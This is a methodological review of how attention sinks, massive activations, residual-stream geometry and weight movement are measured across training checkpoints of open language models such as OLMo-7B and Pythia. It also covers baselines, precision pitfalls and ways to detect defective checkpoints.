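A small value norm on the sink also does not show that the head is inactive, since the head may attend elsewhere. The length of the head's output, averaged over queries, measures its activity directly. Across 14 finished models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove an average of 4.6% of heads when they selected them by attention to the first token, and 12.2% when they used the best of their other measures for each model. The best measure was usually the average output length relative to other heads in the same layer.

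### The OLMo-7B trajectory

Guo and colleagues combined these measurements in one of the first studies to track attention sinks and value norms through the training of a large model. They ran a single prompt, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", through checkpoints of OLMo-7B and took measurements at layer 24, counting from zero. The checkpoints were 500 steps apart up to step 10,000 and much farther apart after that. The statistics at step 150,000 were extreme outliers, so the researchers replaced these values with an average from nearby checkpoints.

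The first token and the full stops were treated as sinks. The total attention they received, averaged over the layer's heads, rose rapidly at the start of training and then stayed between 0.9 and 1.

The value norms, measured after the output matrix, fell for every token at first. They then levelled off for most tokens but fell much further for the sinks, mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The early fall is a reason to compare sinks with other tokens at each checkpoint, because a plot of the first token alone would not show that every token's value norm was shrinking at that stage.

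The logit gap for the first token grew over the same period, from step 10,000 to step 100,000. The sinks therefore kept strengthening after their attention weights had nearly reached the maximum, as expected from the table of gaps and weights.

The attention curve settled, but the length of the first token's residual vector grew linearly with the number of steps throughout training. The lengths of the other tokens' residual vectors converged to a small value.

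Guo and colleagues derived predictions for these curves from small transformers trained on an artificial task. In their summary, they mark three predictions as consistent with their language model results: the sink's value norm falls, its residual norm grows linearly, and the logits on the sink become nearly identical whichever token is attending. They mark a fourth, that the logit gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time, as inconclusive for language models, although they describe the growth between steps 10,000 and 100,000 as approximately logarithmic. They have only four checkpoints in that range, at steps 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000. These are enough to show that the gap grew, but several other smooth curves would fit them about as well as a logarithm. The evidence for when the value norms fall comes from the same four checkpoints.

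The evidence for nearly identical logits comes from the finished model. Guo and colleagues appended each of 128 random tokens separately to the prompt and recorded its logits on each earlier token. The logits on the first token and the full stop varied much less than those on the other tokens. Repeating this test at each checkpoint would show when the pattern formed.

Because one prompt could be unusual, they repeated the training curves on 128 Wikipedia extracts of eight tokens each, defining the sinks in each head as the two tokens with the highest attention mass. Strong sinks again formed early in nearly all heads and extracts, and the first token's residual norm again grew linearly. But only the first token's value norm fell far below the rest, whereas on the original prompt the full stops' value norms had fallen too. The definition may explain this difference, since picking the top two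 tokens gives every head a second "sink" even if it has only one, and many eight-token extracts contain no full stop.

### What uniform attention would give

A sink share of 0.9 is impressive only in relation to what the same tokens would get from a head with no preference. The simplest baseline is a head that divides each query's attention equally among the tokens it can see. The first query sees only itself, the second gives 1/2 to each of two tokens, the third 1/3 to each of three, and so on. Averaged over all queries, token *j* receives

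[1/*j* + 1/(*j*+1) + … + 1/*n*] / *n*

If "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." is eight tokens long, the full stops are tokens 4 and 8. The shares under uniform attention depend on the averaging:

| Average over | First token | First full stop | Second full stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight queries | 34.0% | 11.1% | 1.6% | 46.6% |
| For each token, the queries that see it | 34.0% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 64.2% |
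| All queries except the first | 24.5% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 39.0% |
| The last query only | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

An average over all queries therefore starts at about 47% before any sink has formed. For the Wikipedia extracts, Guo and colleagues used the second kind of average, which covers a different set of queries for each token. Under uniform attention, the averages for all eight tokens add up to 153%, so the sum for two or three sinks is not a share of the total attention.

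The percentage also depends on the token count. If the tokenizer split "Summer" in two, or if the software added a start token that then served as the first sink, the prompt would have nine tokens and the 47% would drop to 41%. Printing the tokens is enough to check this.

The OLMo result holds under any of these baselines, since 0.9 is well above 64%, but the size of the effect changes. One way to correct for the baseline is to use (observed − baseline) / (1 − baseline), which is 0 for uniform attention and 1 when the sinks receive all the attention. With the 47% baseline, an observed share of 0.95 becomes 0.91, while a share of 0.5, which might look like a half-formed sink on a plot, becomes 0.06.

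Short texts distort sink rates even more. Under uniform attention, the first token's share is 34% in a text of eight tokens, 7.4% in one of 64 and 2.4% in one of 256. This share exceeds Gu and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 in any text of nine tokens or fewer, so an untrained model with uniform attention would have a sink rate of 100% on an eight-token prompt. Gu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length at 64 tokens.

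Real models are close to the uniform baseline at the start of training. Xu followed the head that became Pythia 1B's strongest induction head and found that, up to 134 million tokens, it gave the position it would later target no more attention than the baseline position. If a suite includes step 0, measuring that checkpoint is better than calculating a baseline, because the measurement reflects any unevenness in the random starting weights and uses the study's own tokenizer and averaging.

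### Choosing the text

With a single sentence, a researcher can plot a curve for each token and see, for example, the full stop diverging from the words around it. But the results may depend on the sentence chosen. The first token in the OLMo prompt is always "Summer", so a researcher can't use the curves to separate the effect of being first from the effect of being that word.

A larger sample of natural text is closer to what the model was trained on, but heads react differently to different kinds of text. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles and to other tokens on computer code. Removing it raised the loss considerably on code but had little effect on Wikipedia. A second head in the same layer showed the opposite tendency. Gu and colleagues, however, report that their sink rate hardly varied across the 17 kinds of text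 in the Pile. These findings are compatible because the rate for the whole model can stay the same if some heads become sinks on code while others stop. A sample of mixed text is adequate for tracking a model-wide rate, but a study of individual heads should measure each kind of text separately.

Random tokens remove the influence of meaning and grammar. Gu and colleagues compared the sink rates of finished models on natural text, on random tokens and on a single token repeated throughout:

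| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Sinks don't require meaningful text, although Mistral's sink rate drops by 22 points without it. The zeros occur because Mistral and Llama encode position only when comparing queries with keys, not in the value vectors. When all the tokens are the same, each attention block averages identical vectors, so every position ends up with the same residual vector. Every copy then has the massive activation that normally marks the first token, and attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a different position vector to each token at the start, which keeps the copies distinct.

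Studies of Pythia have measured attention sinks on both real text and random tokens. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, ran school mathematics problems through checkpoints of Pythia 410M and 6.9B. The sink rate and the length of the first token's residual vector rose together at around step 1,000. Xu ran sequences of 256 random tokens through Pythia 1B and found no sink heads at step 512 but some at step 3,000, the next checkpoint measured. The two results roughly agree on the timing despite the different inputs and thresholds, though Xu's checkpoints are too far apart to test the agreement closely. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also note that sink rates vary with the prompt, so each checkpoint needs to be tested on the same texts.

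Text length should also stay the same across checkpoints. Gu and colleagues found that sink rates tend to fall as texts get longer, and fall more steeply when the threshold is higher. If one checkpoint is tested on short texts and another on long ones, the difference in their sink rates could come entirely from the input.

### Models with no start-of-text token

Llama and Mistral were trained with a special token at the start of every sequence, but Pythia, Qwen and OLMo were not. This token is often written BOS, for "beginning of sequence". Papers sometimes use "BOS" for the first token of any text, even when it is an ordinary word.

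OLMo forms an attention sink on the first token. To see why, Guo and colleagues shuffled the words of their prompt so that it began with an uncapitalized word that would rarely open a sentence. Many heads in layer 24 still divided their attention between the first token and the first full stop. Being first is enough for a token to attract attention, but the full stop's share shows that the kind of token also matters.

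Software can add a start token without the user noticing, which could change the sink rate as much as Peng and colleagues found in Mistral. If the model never saw a start token in training, adding one means the measurement describes the model's response to an unfamiliar input. The best practice is to follow the format used in training. For models without a start token, a study should also use many texts with different first words, as Guo and colleagues did with the Wikipedia extracts.

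### Averages that conceal differences between heads

The OLMo curves are averages over the heads of one layer. In a layer of 32 heads, an average sink share of 0.95 could mean that every head is at 0.95, or that 30 heads are at 1 and two are at 0.2. Those two might be the only heads in the layer that copy information between tokens in that text.

The average is most ambiguous while it is still rising. An average of 0.5 across 32 heads could mean that every head has a half-formed sink, or that 16 heads have complete sinks and the rest have none. If each head switched abruptly but at a different time, the average would rise smoothly, which could wrongly suggest that each sink develops gradually. Plotting a separate curve for each head distinguishes gradual from abrupt formation.

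The share of sink heads across a whole model may not match the share in any single layer. In Xu's counts for Pythia 1B at step 10,000, 30% of all heads were sinks, but the share was seven out of eight in layer 4 and zero in layers 0 to 3.

A median over all heads also conceals differences between types of head. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) measures, at 13 Pythia checkpoints, how much a head's attention matrix can temporarily amplify a signal. By the end of training, the median for induction heads had fallen to −2.81, while previous-token heads had stayed positive, at about 0.5.

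A grid with one row per head and one column per checkpoint, coloured by sink strength, shows whether heads change together or one at a time. If a study has room for only one curve, it can at least show the highest and lowest tenth of heads alongside the average.

### Half precision and early checkpoints

Researchers usually run large models in 16-bit numbers to save memory. Xu did this for OLMo and OLMoE but had to use 32-bit numbers for the early checkpoints of Pythia 1B, because the ratios of target attention to baseline attention came out undefined in 16-bit. Xu attributes this to the baseline values in a nearly random model being too small for fp16, the common 16-bit format.

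Uniform attention alone would not cause this. With 256 tokens, each weight is 1/256, or about 0.004, and fp16 can represent positive numbers down to about 0.00000006. Either some weights were far smaller than 1/256, or another part of the calculation failed, such as an intermediate number exceeding fp16's maximum of 65,504. Counting the zeros, infinities and undefined values in the attention weights would show which, and checking that each query's weights add up to 1 would catch many other errors.

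Averaging can introduce errors even when every weight is correct. If a program adds up weights of 1/256 in fp16, the running total stops growing at 8, after 2,048 additions. Neighbouring fp16 numbers just above 8 are 1/128 apart, so adding 1/256 rounds back to 8. An average over 10,000 queries would come out at about a fifth of its true value. Keeping the totals in 32-bit numbers prevents this.

The alternative 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but is less precise. Between 0.5 and 1, its values are about 0.004 apart, so it cannot distinguish a sink at 0.997 from one at 0.998. This is another reason to track the logit gap once sinks are strong, and to calculate it in 32-bit numbers.

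A study should use the same numerical precision at every checkpoint of a run. If it uses 32-bit numbers for early checkpoints and 16-bit numbers for later ones, it should measure at least one checkpoint in both formats, so that readers don't mistake a change of format for a change in the model.

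## Measuring the residual stream, large activations and weights through a training run

Every attention head reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so a change in the stream can affect many heads at once. Some statistics of the stream measure the size of its vectors, and others describe their directions. Researchers can also compute statistics of the weights that produce the stream, without running any text through the model.

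### Residual norms by layer and token

The residual norm is the length of a token's vector after a layer has added its outputs. Some researchers report the root mean square instead because it makes wide and narrow models easier to compare. It is the length divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and root mean square of about 3.5.

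An average over tokens can be misleading. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the other 63 have length 10, the average is about 25, which describes none of them. The first token therefore needs its own curve.

The choice of layer also affects what a study finds. Sun and colleagues found that in fully trained pre-norm models, one or two early blocks write the massive activations, which stay in the stream until blocks near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values. A study that measured only the last layer could therefore miss them at every checkpoint. If training moved the writing from layer 6 to layer 4, a study of a single early layer could mistake that move for growth. The linear growth of OLMo-7B's first-token norm was measured only at layer 24, so it doesn't show what happened at other depths.

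### The largest activation and the median

*Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), an early survey of these statistics by the AI safety company Conjecture, covered Pythia models at 142 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps. On a random batch of Pile text, the largest absolute value in the residual stream rose quickly, peaked and then slowly declined. The first few blocks never had large outliers, and in the last layer the outliers had almost disappeared by the end of training. One of the researchers later said similar analyses of the company's internal models had produced similar results, but gave no details that outsiders could check.

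Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed a relative measure through nine Pythia sizes, from 14M to 12B:

ratio = (largest absolute entry in a layer) / (median absolute entry in that layer)

The ratio was averaged over ten text sequences at 37 or more checkpoints per model. No model had massive activations at step 0. By the last step, the highest ratio in any layer was 83 in the 14M model, 2,350 in the 1.4B model and 3,200 in the 12B model.

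The curves had two shapes. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio rose fast, peaked within about 60,000 steps and then fell. In the middle layers it climbed roughly logarithmically and was still rising at step 143,000. One formula with five adjustable numbers fits both shapes:

f(t) = A·e^(−λx)·log x + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here *t* is the training step, A sets the height, γ and t₀ stretch and shift the time axis, λ controls the decay, and K is the level the curve eventually approaches. The curve peaks where λ·x·log x = 1, which is at x ≈ 5.7 for λ = 0.1 and x ≈ 29.5 for λ = 0.01. A small λ can therefore push the peak beyond the end of training.

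The formula's average R², the share of a curve's variation that it accounts for, was 0.984 across all 188 layers. This shows that the curves are smooth and simple, but many formulas with five free parameters could fit such curves well. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues say they have no theoretical justification for this one. For the middle layers, the formula also implies a later peak and decline that no Pythia checkpoint shows. Fitting the formula to the first half of the checkpoints and using it to predict the second half would be a harder test.

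They also tried to predict the five numbers from design features such as the model's depth, width and number of heads. On layers held out for testing, the best R² was 0.85 for K but only 0.06 for γ, which strongly affects when the peak comes. Even the result for K may not carry over to a new design, because the 188 layers come from just nine closely related models.

The ratio rises in the middle layers, while Conjecture found that the largest values decline. McClendon and colleagues explain that these findings can both be true because the median also falls during training and can fall faster. If the largest entry drops from 400 to 300 while the median drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the ratio rises from 1,000 to 1,500. A study should therefore plot the largest value and the median separately as well as their ratio.

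The ratio also can't show whether only one entry is much larger than the rest or several are. McClendon and colleagues sort the first token's entries by size and find the largest ratio between neighbours, which they call isolation. For entries of 300, 280, 250, 15 and 14, the largest ratio is between the third and fourth, so isolation is 250/15, or about 17. In Pythia 410M, the ratio of largest to median had mostly settled by step 10,000, but isolation kept growing and reached about 17 at the end of training. The three entries that were largest at the end had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000. The step at which a researcher would say this model's massive activations formed would therefore depend on which of these measurements they chose.

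*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compared training stages of Ling-mini, an open model outside the Pythia family. Ling-mini's largest activation grew by a factor of only 1.34 between the stages measured, far less than the differences between model families. Comparisons between families should still match training stages where possible.

### Effective rank

A set of vectors may have thousands of entries each and still vary along only a few directions. To measure this, researchers find the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most and compute the share *p* of the total variance that lies along each one. Two common summaries are:

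- effective rank = e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)
- participation ratio = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Both equal *k* if the variance is spread evenly over *k* directions, and both approach 1 if a single direction dominates.

For the four vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the squared entries add up to 18 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. H is 0.325, the effective rank is 1.38 and the participation ratio is 1.22. If the shorter pair grew to (0, 3) and (0, −3), the effective rank and participation ratio would both rise to 2.

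Some researchers compute the shares from singular values, which are the square roots of those sums. In the example, the singular values are 4.24 and 1.41, so the shares become 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective rank rises to 1.75. Effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if both papers compute the shares the same way. The effective rank also cannot exceed the number of vectors, so 100 texts with one vector each give an effective rank of at most 100.

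A single long vector can determine the effective rank. Suppose again that the first of 64 tokens has length 1,000, and that the other 63 have length 10 and are perpendicular to one another. The effective rank would be 63 without the first token but is below 1.1 with it, because that token accounts for 1,000,000 of the total squared length of 1,006,300, or 99.4%. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that, in general, the leading direction's share of the total squared length is at least the first token's share, and that it is larger if other tokens point the same way.

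In the Pythia checkpoints, H over the tokens of a text fell at around step 1,000, as the first token's norm and the sink rate rose. A large enough norm forces H down, so the fall is not separate evidence that the model had begun to compress the text. Recomputing H without the first token would show whether the other tokens' vectors had also become more alike.

Other measures of the same vectors can change differently during training. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) tracked the smallest singular value, which describes the weakest direction, at eight checkpoints of Pythia 1B. At step 1, its value in the last block was about 12 times its value in the starting vectors. This ratio was 299 at step 50,000 and 206 at the end. The neighbouring checkpoints were at steps 25,000 and 100,000, so the true peak could be anywhere between them. Unlike effective rank, the smallest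 singular value also grows if all the vectors get longer.

### Expansion and compression during pretraining

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used only the last token's vector from each text, which avoided the first token's long vector. It studied Pythia models from 160M to 12B and OLMo 2 at 1B and 7B, using 15,000 web texts. It mainly measured the final layer and computed the shares from variances.

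Although the loss fell almost steadily, the effective rank changed direction twice. It collapsed during learning rate warmup, when the models' output was repetitive and did not depend on the context. It then grew two- to threefold before falling again as variance concentrated in the leading directions. Intermediate layers showed the same pattern. OLMo 2 7B may have gone through more than these three phases, with further rises and falls late in training.

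Li and colleagues compared these phases with what the models could do. They measured how closely a Pythia model's probabilities matched a simple count of which words followed the longest matching phrase in the training data, and found that the match peaked near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the later compression, while accuracy on the science questions in SciQ improved throughout both phases. The researchers describe these links as mainly correlational. Many other properties change over the same steps, so the timing alone doesn't establish that compression improves factual recall.

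They also looked for a cause in a much simpler model, with linear features and a softmax over classes. It went through the same phases when some classes were more common than others and classes outnumbered dimensions, as tokens do in a language model, where their frequencies also vary. The compression disappeared when they made the classes equally common or gave the model at least as many dimensions as classes. Ordinary training can therefore produce the pattern without attention, but a transformer may produce it through a different process.

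Weak directions can matter to a model's performance even when the effective rank, which the strongest directions dominate, is low. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in Pythia 1B, SciQ accuracy fell from 84% to 23%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 85%.

### When layers reach their final state

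To see when a layer settles, researchers can compare its output at each checkpoint with its output at the last one. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does this for a whole set of tokens. If A and B hold the two checkpoints' outputs for the same tokens, one row per token and with the averages subtracted, then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖·‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if B is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of A, so it ignores changes that preserve the pattern of similarities between tokens.

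CKA depends most on the directions in which activations are largest. Let A be the four vectors from the rank example, and let B be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). Each token's vector keeps its direction, but the long and short pairs swap lengths. AᵀB has two entries of 6 on its diagonal, so the numerator is 72. The denominator is 328, so CKA is only 0.22. A massive activation appearing on one token could lower CKA in the same way, even if nothing changed for the other tokens.

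In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) used CKA to compare the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks during training with their final state, in five Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. They used checkpoints at step 0, the powers of two up to 512, steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then every 10,000 steps. After 20% of training, the average similarity in the 2.8B model was about 0.8 for feed-forward blocks and 0.7 for attention. In the 70M and 160M models it was around 0.5. Early layers settled first at every size. The larger models had higher averages because their later layers also settled early, while those of the small models kept changing until near the end of training.

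Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stable by this point, but a similarity of 0.7 still allows substantial change. The learning rate could also explain the difference between sizes. Pythia's larger models trained with smaller learning rates, so their weights may have moved less after the first phase regardless of capacity. The researchers favour an explanation based on the rank of the weights. In larger models, the matrices that write to the residual stream used a larger share of their available dimensions, and that share stayed steadier. They note that this, too, is only a correlation.

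### How the weights move

Weights can be compared directly. The distance between the weights at successive checkpoints is ‖w(t+1) − w(t)‖, and dividing it by ‖w(t)‖ gives the relative change. The distance from the starting weights measures net movement, which can be much smaller than the distance travelled. If a weight rises by 1 between two checkpoints and falls by 1 before the next, it has travelled 2 but its net movement is 0. Published checkpoints also don't show reversals between them.

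Conjecture found that feed-forward weights moved quickly away from their starting values. The distance peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, then declined or levelled off. The distances for the combined query-key-value matrices changed less regularly, and at around step 20,000 they jumped or began to diverge between layers. At about the same time, the distribution of query-key-value weights went from roughly Gaussian to having many more extreme values.

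Wang and colleagues measured whether weights keep moving in the same direction, which distances do not show. They calculated the share of weights whose latest change had the same sign as their net change over the next five checkpoints. Random movement would give a share of 0.5. In Pythia 70M, the share fell below 0.5 early on and stayed there for query-key-value, attention-output and feed-forward (MLP) weights. This means a weight that had just risen was more likely than not to be lower five checkpoints later.

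The three kinds of weights then followed different courses. For query-key-value weights, the share turned upwards near step 50,000, when the training loss reached its minimum, and peaked near step 75,000, after the loss had begun to rise. The other two varied less and at different times. Wang and colleagues also searched each matrix for small groups of weights whose next movement lay unusually close to the directions of their last five updates. How long these predictable groups lasted depended on the kind of weight:

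| Weights | Distribution, according to Conjecture | Overlap of predictable groups at adjacent checkpoints in Pythia 70M, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key-value | Many extreme values from about step 20,000 | 0.88 |
| Attention output | Close to Gaussian throughout | 0.33 |
| Feed-forward | Many extreme values within a few thousand steps | 0.14 |

An overlap of 1 would mean that the same groups were predictable at both checkpoints. Most of the predictable feed-forward groups lasted for only one checkpoint.

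These changes do not always coincide with a minimum in the loss. In Pythia 70M and 160M, the loss reached its minimum in the same stretch of training in which the sign-agreement share changed direction. In Pythia 410M, the share rose from about step 85,000 and peaked after step 110,000, although the loss had no minimum in the period measured. The loss curve alone would have given a researcher no reason to examine those checkpoints.

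Between steps 19,000 and 20,000 of Pythia 70M's training, the number of predictable query-key-value groups fell from 51 to 3, apparently because the threshold for counting them changed. Wang and colleagues recalculated that threshold at every checkpoint from randomly regrouped weights, and it dropped from 0.99 to 0.72. The groups themselves barely changed, with the typical fraction of their next movement that lay outside recent directions going from 0.996 to 0.995. A plot of the count alone would have suggested a sudden reorganization of the attention weights. The drop in the count coincides with the change in distribution that Conjecture saw near step 20,000, but the two may be unrelated. Conjecture found its change at the same point in every model size, while the drop came anywhere from step 25,000 to step 71,000 in four other sizes and did not occur in the 1.4B model.

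### What a norm curve cannot show

Pre-norm blocks discard a vector's length, so training could double every residual norm without changing the model's predictions. A vector can also rotate without changing length, which changes the information available to later blocks but leaves the norm curve flat.

Norms also depend on the training settings. Weight decay multiplies the weights at each step by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is now the decay coefficient. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, 10,000 steps of decay alone would shrink a weight to 37% of its size. Gradient updates counteract this shrinkage, and the norm rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger. A falling learning rate weakens both effects, which alone can change the slope of the norm curve.

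Conjecture found that the norms of feed-forward weights rose, peaked and declined, and suspected that weight decay was the cause. McClendon and colleagues later tested the effect of weight decay on activations by continuing their own training runs from a checkpoint near the peak. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined as scheduled. In separate runs with different decay coefficients (λ), the peak size of the largest activation varied roughly as 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ would roughly halve the peak. Two models could therefore have very different activation curves just because their developers chose different decay settings.

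The changes near step 20,000 could not have marked the end of the learning-rate warm-up, a possibility Conjecture also raised, because Wang and colleagues give the length of Pythia's warm-up as 1,430 steps. The rise in first-token norms at around step 1,000 falls within the warm-up, and its timing might shift if the warm-up were longer. Plotting the learning rate beneath a norm curve shows when changes in the two coincide, but only runs with different schedules can show whether the schedule caused the changes in the norm.

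## Finding defective checkpoints and deciding whether to average

A point far from the rest of a training curve can come from a faulty file, a loss spike (a sudden, usually temporary rise in the loss) or a lasting change in the model. Researchers have found isolated checkpoints of this kind in OLMo-7B and Pythia 1B. They replaced the OLMo checkpoint's statistics with an average of those from neighbouring checkpoints, and discarded every measurement that used the Pythia checkpoint.

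### Step 150,000 of OLMo-7B

Guo and colleagues guessed that a system failure caused the OLMo outlier. The nearest checkpoints on their grid for the replacement average were at steps 100,000 and 200,000.

If the system failure happened while a computer was writing the file, it would have damaged only that file. If the failure was a processor corrupting the weights in memory, training would have continued from the corrupted weights, and later checkpoints would show the effects unless Ai2 had restarted from an earlier one.

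The file could also contain intact weights from another step, like the mislabelled Pythia-2.8B file for step 64,000. Guo and colleagues studied a model that Ai2 hosts in the repository *OLMo-7B-0424-hf*, where a user asked whether the checkpoint for step 115,000 was identical to the finished model. If the file for step 150,000 held the final weights, the first token's residual norm would be roughly three times too large, because the norm grows linearly and training ran for about 450,000 steps. Comparing the file with the finished model would show whether they are the same.

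The replacement hardly affects the paper's conclusions, because it changes one of about 30 points on each curve and the sinks' value norms had already fallen most of the way by step 100,000. A study looking for a sudden event between steps 100,000 and 200,000 would have lost its only measurement in that range.

### Step 116,000 of Pythia 1B

Wang and colleagues had stronger evidence about their outlier because they compared the weights directly. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 nearly matched, while those at step 116,000 differed from both. They concluded that the step 116,000 checkpoint came from a different training run. It was also the only checkpoint of this model that EleutherAI had exported with a different release process.

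The file's history supports this account. EleutherAI publishes Pythia on Hugging Face, where each checkpoint has its own branch. The Pythia 1B branch for step 116,000 at first contained only a settings file, as the user snimu reported in *Step 116.000 has no files*. In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, the user yumpus listed the same gap along with ten missing checkpoints of Pythia 12B. A maintainer replied that the 12B files were now in place and that the 1B file would follow. In the file listing of EleutherAI's *pythia-1b*, the weights are about a year newer than the branch. According to Wang and colleagues, the weights were wrong from that first upload, so reverting to an earlier version of the file would not help.

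EleutherAI trained the published 1B model in bfloat16 because another 1B run, in fp16, had a loss spike late in training that could not be resolved. The stray weights might have come from that run, but the spike alone does not establish this.

One defective save can affect many measurements. Wang and colleagues' standard test extends five saves on either side of the one tested, so the test at step 120,000 spans steps 115,000 to 125,000. A defect at step 116,000 affects seven of the 123 tests. The tests at steps 116,000 to 121,000 use that save as part of the past, and the test at step 111,000 uses it as the end point. Across the six prediction distances they tried, from one save to 14, the defect affected 42 of 738 measurements, and they masked all 42.

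Without the mask, the weights would have appeared to jump to the foreign state and back, so almost every weight would have seemed to reverse direction at once. Researchers studying how weights move could have mistaken this for a real finding.

### Separating a bad file from a spike or a real change

Before testing the file, it helps to measure how unusual the point is. A simple way is to subtract the average of the two neighbouring values from each value and compare the results across the run. In the invented series 10, 11, 90, 13, 14, from five evenly spaced saves, the middle value is 78 above its neighbours' average. The values on either side of it are each 39 below theirs, but only because the bad value is one of their neighbours. Researchers should therefore set aside the largest outlier and recalculate before judging the others.

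With enough statistics, some will look extreme by chance. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and 154 checkpoints, so measuring one statistic per head at each checkpoint gives 19,712 values. A single odd value for one head is therefore weak evidence that a checkpoint is defective.

The following table lists what each test would be likely to show.

| Test | Damaged or wrong file | Loss spike | Lasting change |
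|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | Very high if the weights are scrambled; normal if they come from another healthy run | Above the trend | On the trend, or at a new level |
| Weight distance to both neighbours | Large to both, while the neighbours are close to each other | Can be large, and later saves usually stay displaced | Ordinary, or one large move that later saves do not undo |
| Unrelated statistics | Most of them shift | Many shift, and some recover | Mainly the related ones shift |
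| File history | Late upload, different export process or duplicate contents | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |
| Training log | Smooth | Loss and update sizes jump | Smooth, or a planned change nearby |
| Second copy of the save | May differ | Same result | Same result |

**Held-out loss.** A model that gave equal probability to each of Pythia's 50,304 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so a loss near that level late in training suggests scrambled weights. A loss identical to the finished model's suggests a mislabelled file. But a normal loss doesn't rule out a defect. The Pythia 160M model that Dahiya and Blondin retrained had almost the same loss as the official one from step 2,000 onwards, so the loss would give little sign if one of its checkpoints were put in the official series.

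**Weight distance.** This test can detect a checkpoint from another run even when its loss is normal. If the weights at the two neighbouring checkpoints have length 100 and are 3 apart, a checkpoint from the same run should be about 2 from each. A checkpoint of the same length from an unrelated run, pointing in a perpendicular direction, would be 141 from each. Measuring the distance to the final checkpoint is also useful, because a distance of zero would show that the checkpoint is the final one under the wrong label.

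A restart can produce a similar pattern. *K2 Spike 2*, a model card from the LLM360 project, describes a loss spike that began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The developers restarted training from checkpoint 160, and a second spike at checkpoint 186 lasted about eight. They published the spike checkpoints alongside the corresponding normal ones. If a checkpoint from an abandoned branch ended up in the main series, it would also differ noticeably from both neighbours. It would probably be closer to them than a checkpoint from an unrelated run, because the two branches share their earlier training.

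Attention to the sink, the sink's value norm and its residual norm tend to change together, so a change in all three is not strong evidence of a bad file. The evidence would be stronger if unrelated statistics (the token embeddings, the weight norms in every layer and the previous-token heads) had also changed at the same save and returned to normal at the next.

Real changes often extend over many saves. In the July 2024 run of OLMo 7B, Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* found shrinking embedding norms and emerging outlier features in early layers, and suggested that both might have made training less stable. A researcher can see a gradual trend like this only by measuring neighbouring saves. On a grid with gaps of 50,000 steps, a disturbance lasting 30,000 steps can affect at most one point. For the OLMo outlier, the most useful extra measurements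 would therefore be at the closest published saves on both sides.

A checkpoint file that was uploaded late is worth checking but isn't necessarily defective. The ten late files for Pythia 12B are at steps 5,000, 6,000, 35,000, 36,000, 44,000, 49,000, 50,000, 51,000, 58,000 and 59,000. Some are consecutive, so a check of step 50,000 should compare it with steps 48,000 and 52,000, because steps 49,000 and 51,000 were also uploaded late.

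Comparing digests, short fingerprints calculated from each file's contents, can reveal exact duplicates without running the model. If two steps have the same digest, at least one is almost certainly mislabeled. Different digests don't prove the weights differ, because converting a file can change its bytes. Pythia Paths compared the last save of the deduplicated 70M model with the repository's default version, which should be the same model. The digests matched in one file format and differed in another.

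**Training logs.** The developers' logs record the loss during training, independently of the files they later uploaded. If the logged loss is smooth around a checkpoint that performs badly, the uploaded file is probably defective. If the logged loss jumps too, the checkpoint may accurately reflect a spike in training. Marin 32B's developers, who trained another open model, found that unusually large weight updates always came before their loss spikes, so a log of update sizes is also useful. Most of their spikes passed, but after one the loss never returned to its earlier plateau.

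Logs that record the loss only occasionally can miss short events. The notes in *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, the public log of a different OLMo run, describe a series of fast spikes from which the model recovered quickly. The developers blamed the spikes on a bad random initialization and let the run continue.

A log may also be combined from several runs. Wang and colleagues checked the joins by comparing losses at steps that appeared in both logs. The losses differed by at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for Pythia 1B but by up to 0.019 for Pythia 410M, so a jump smaller than 0.019 at the 410M join could come from the change of log. The 14M and 31M models have no public training logs, so this test can't be done for them.

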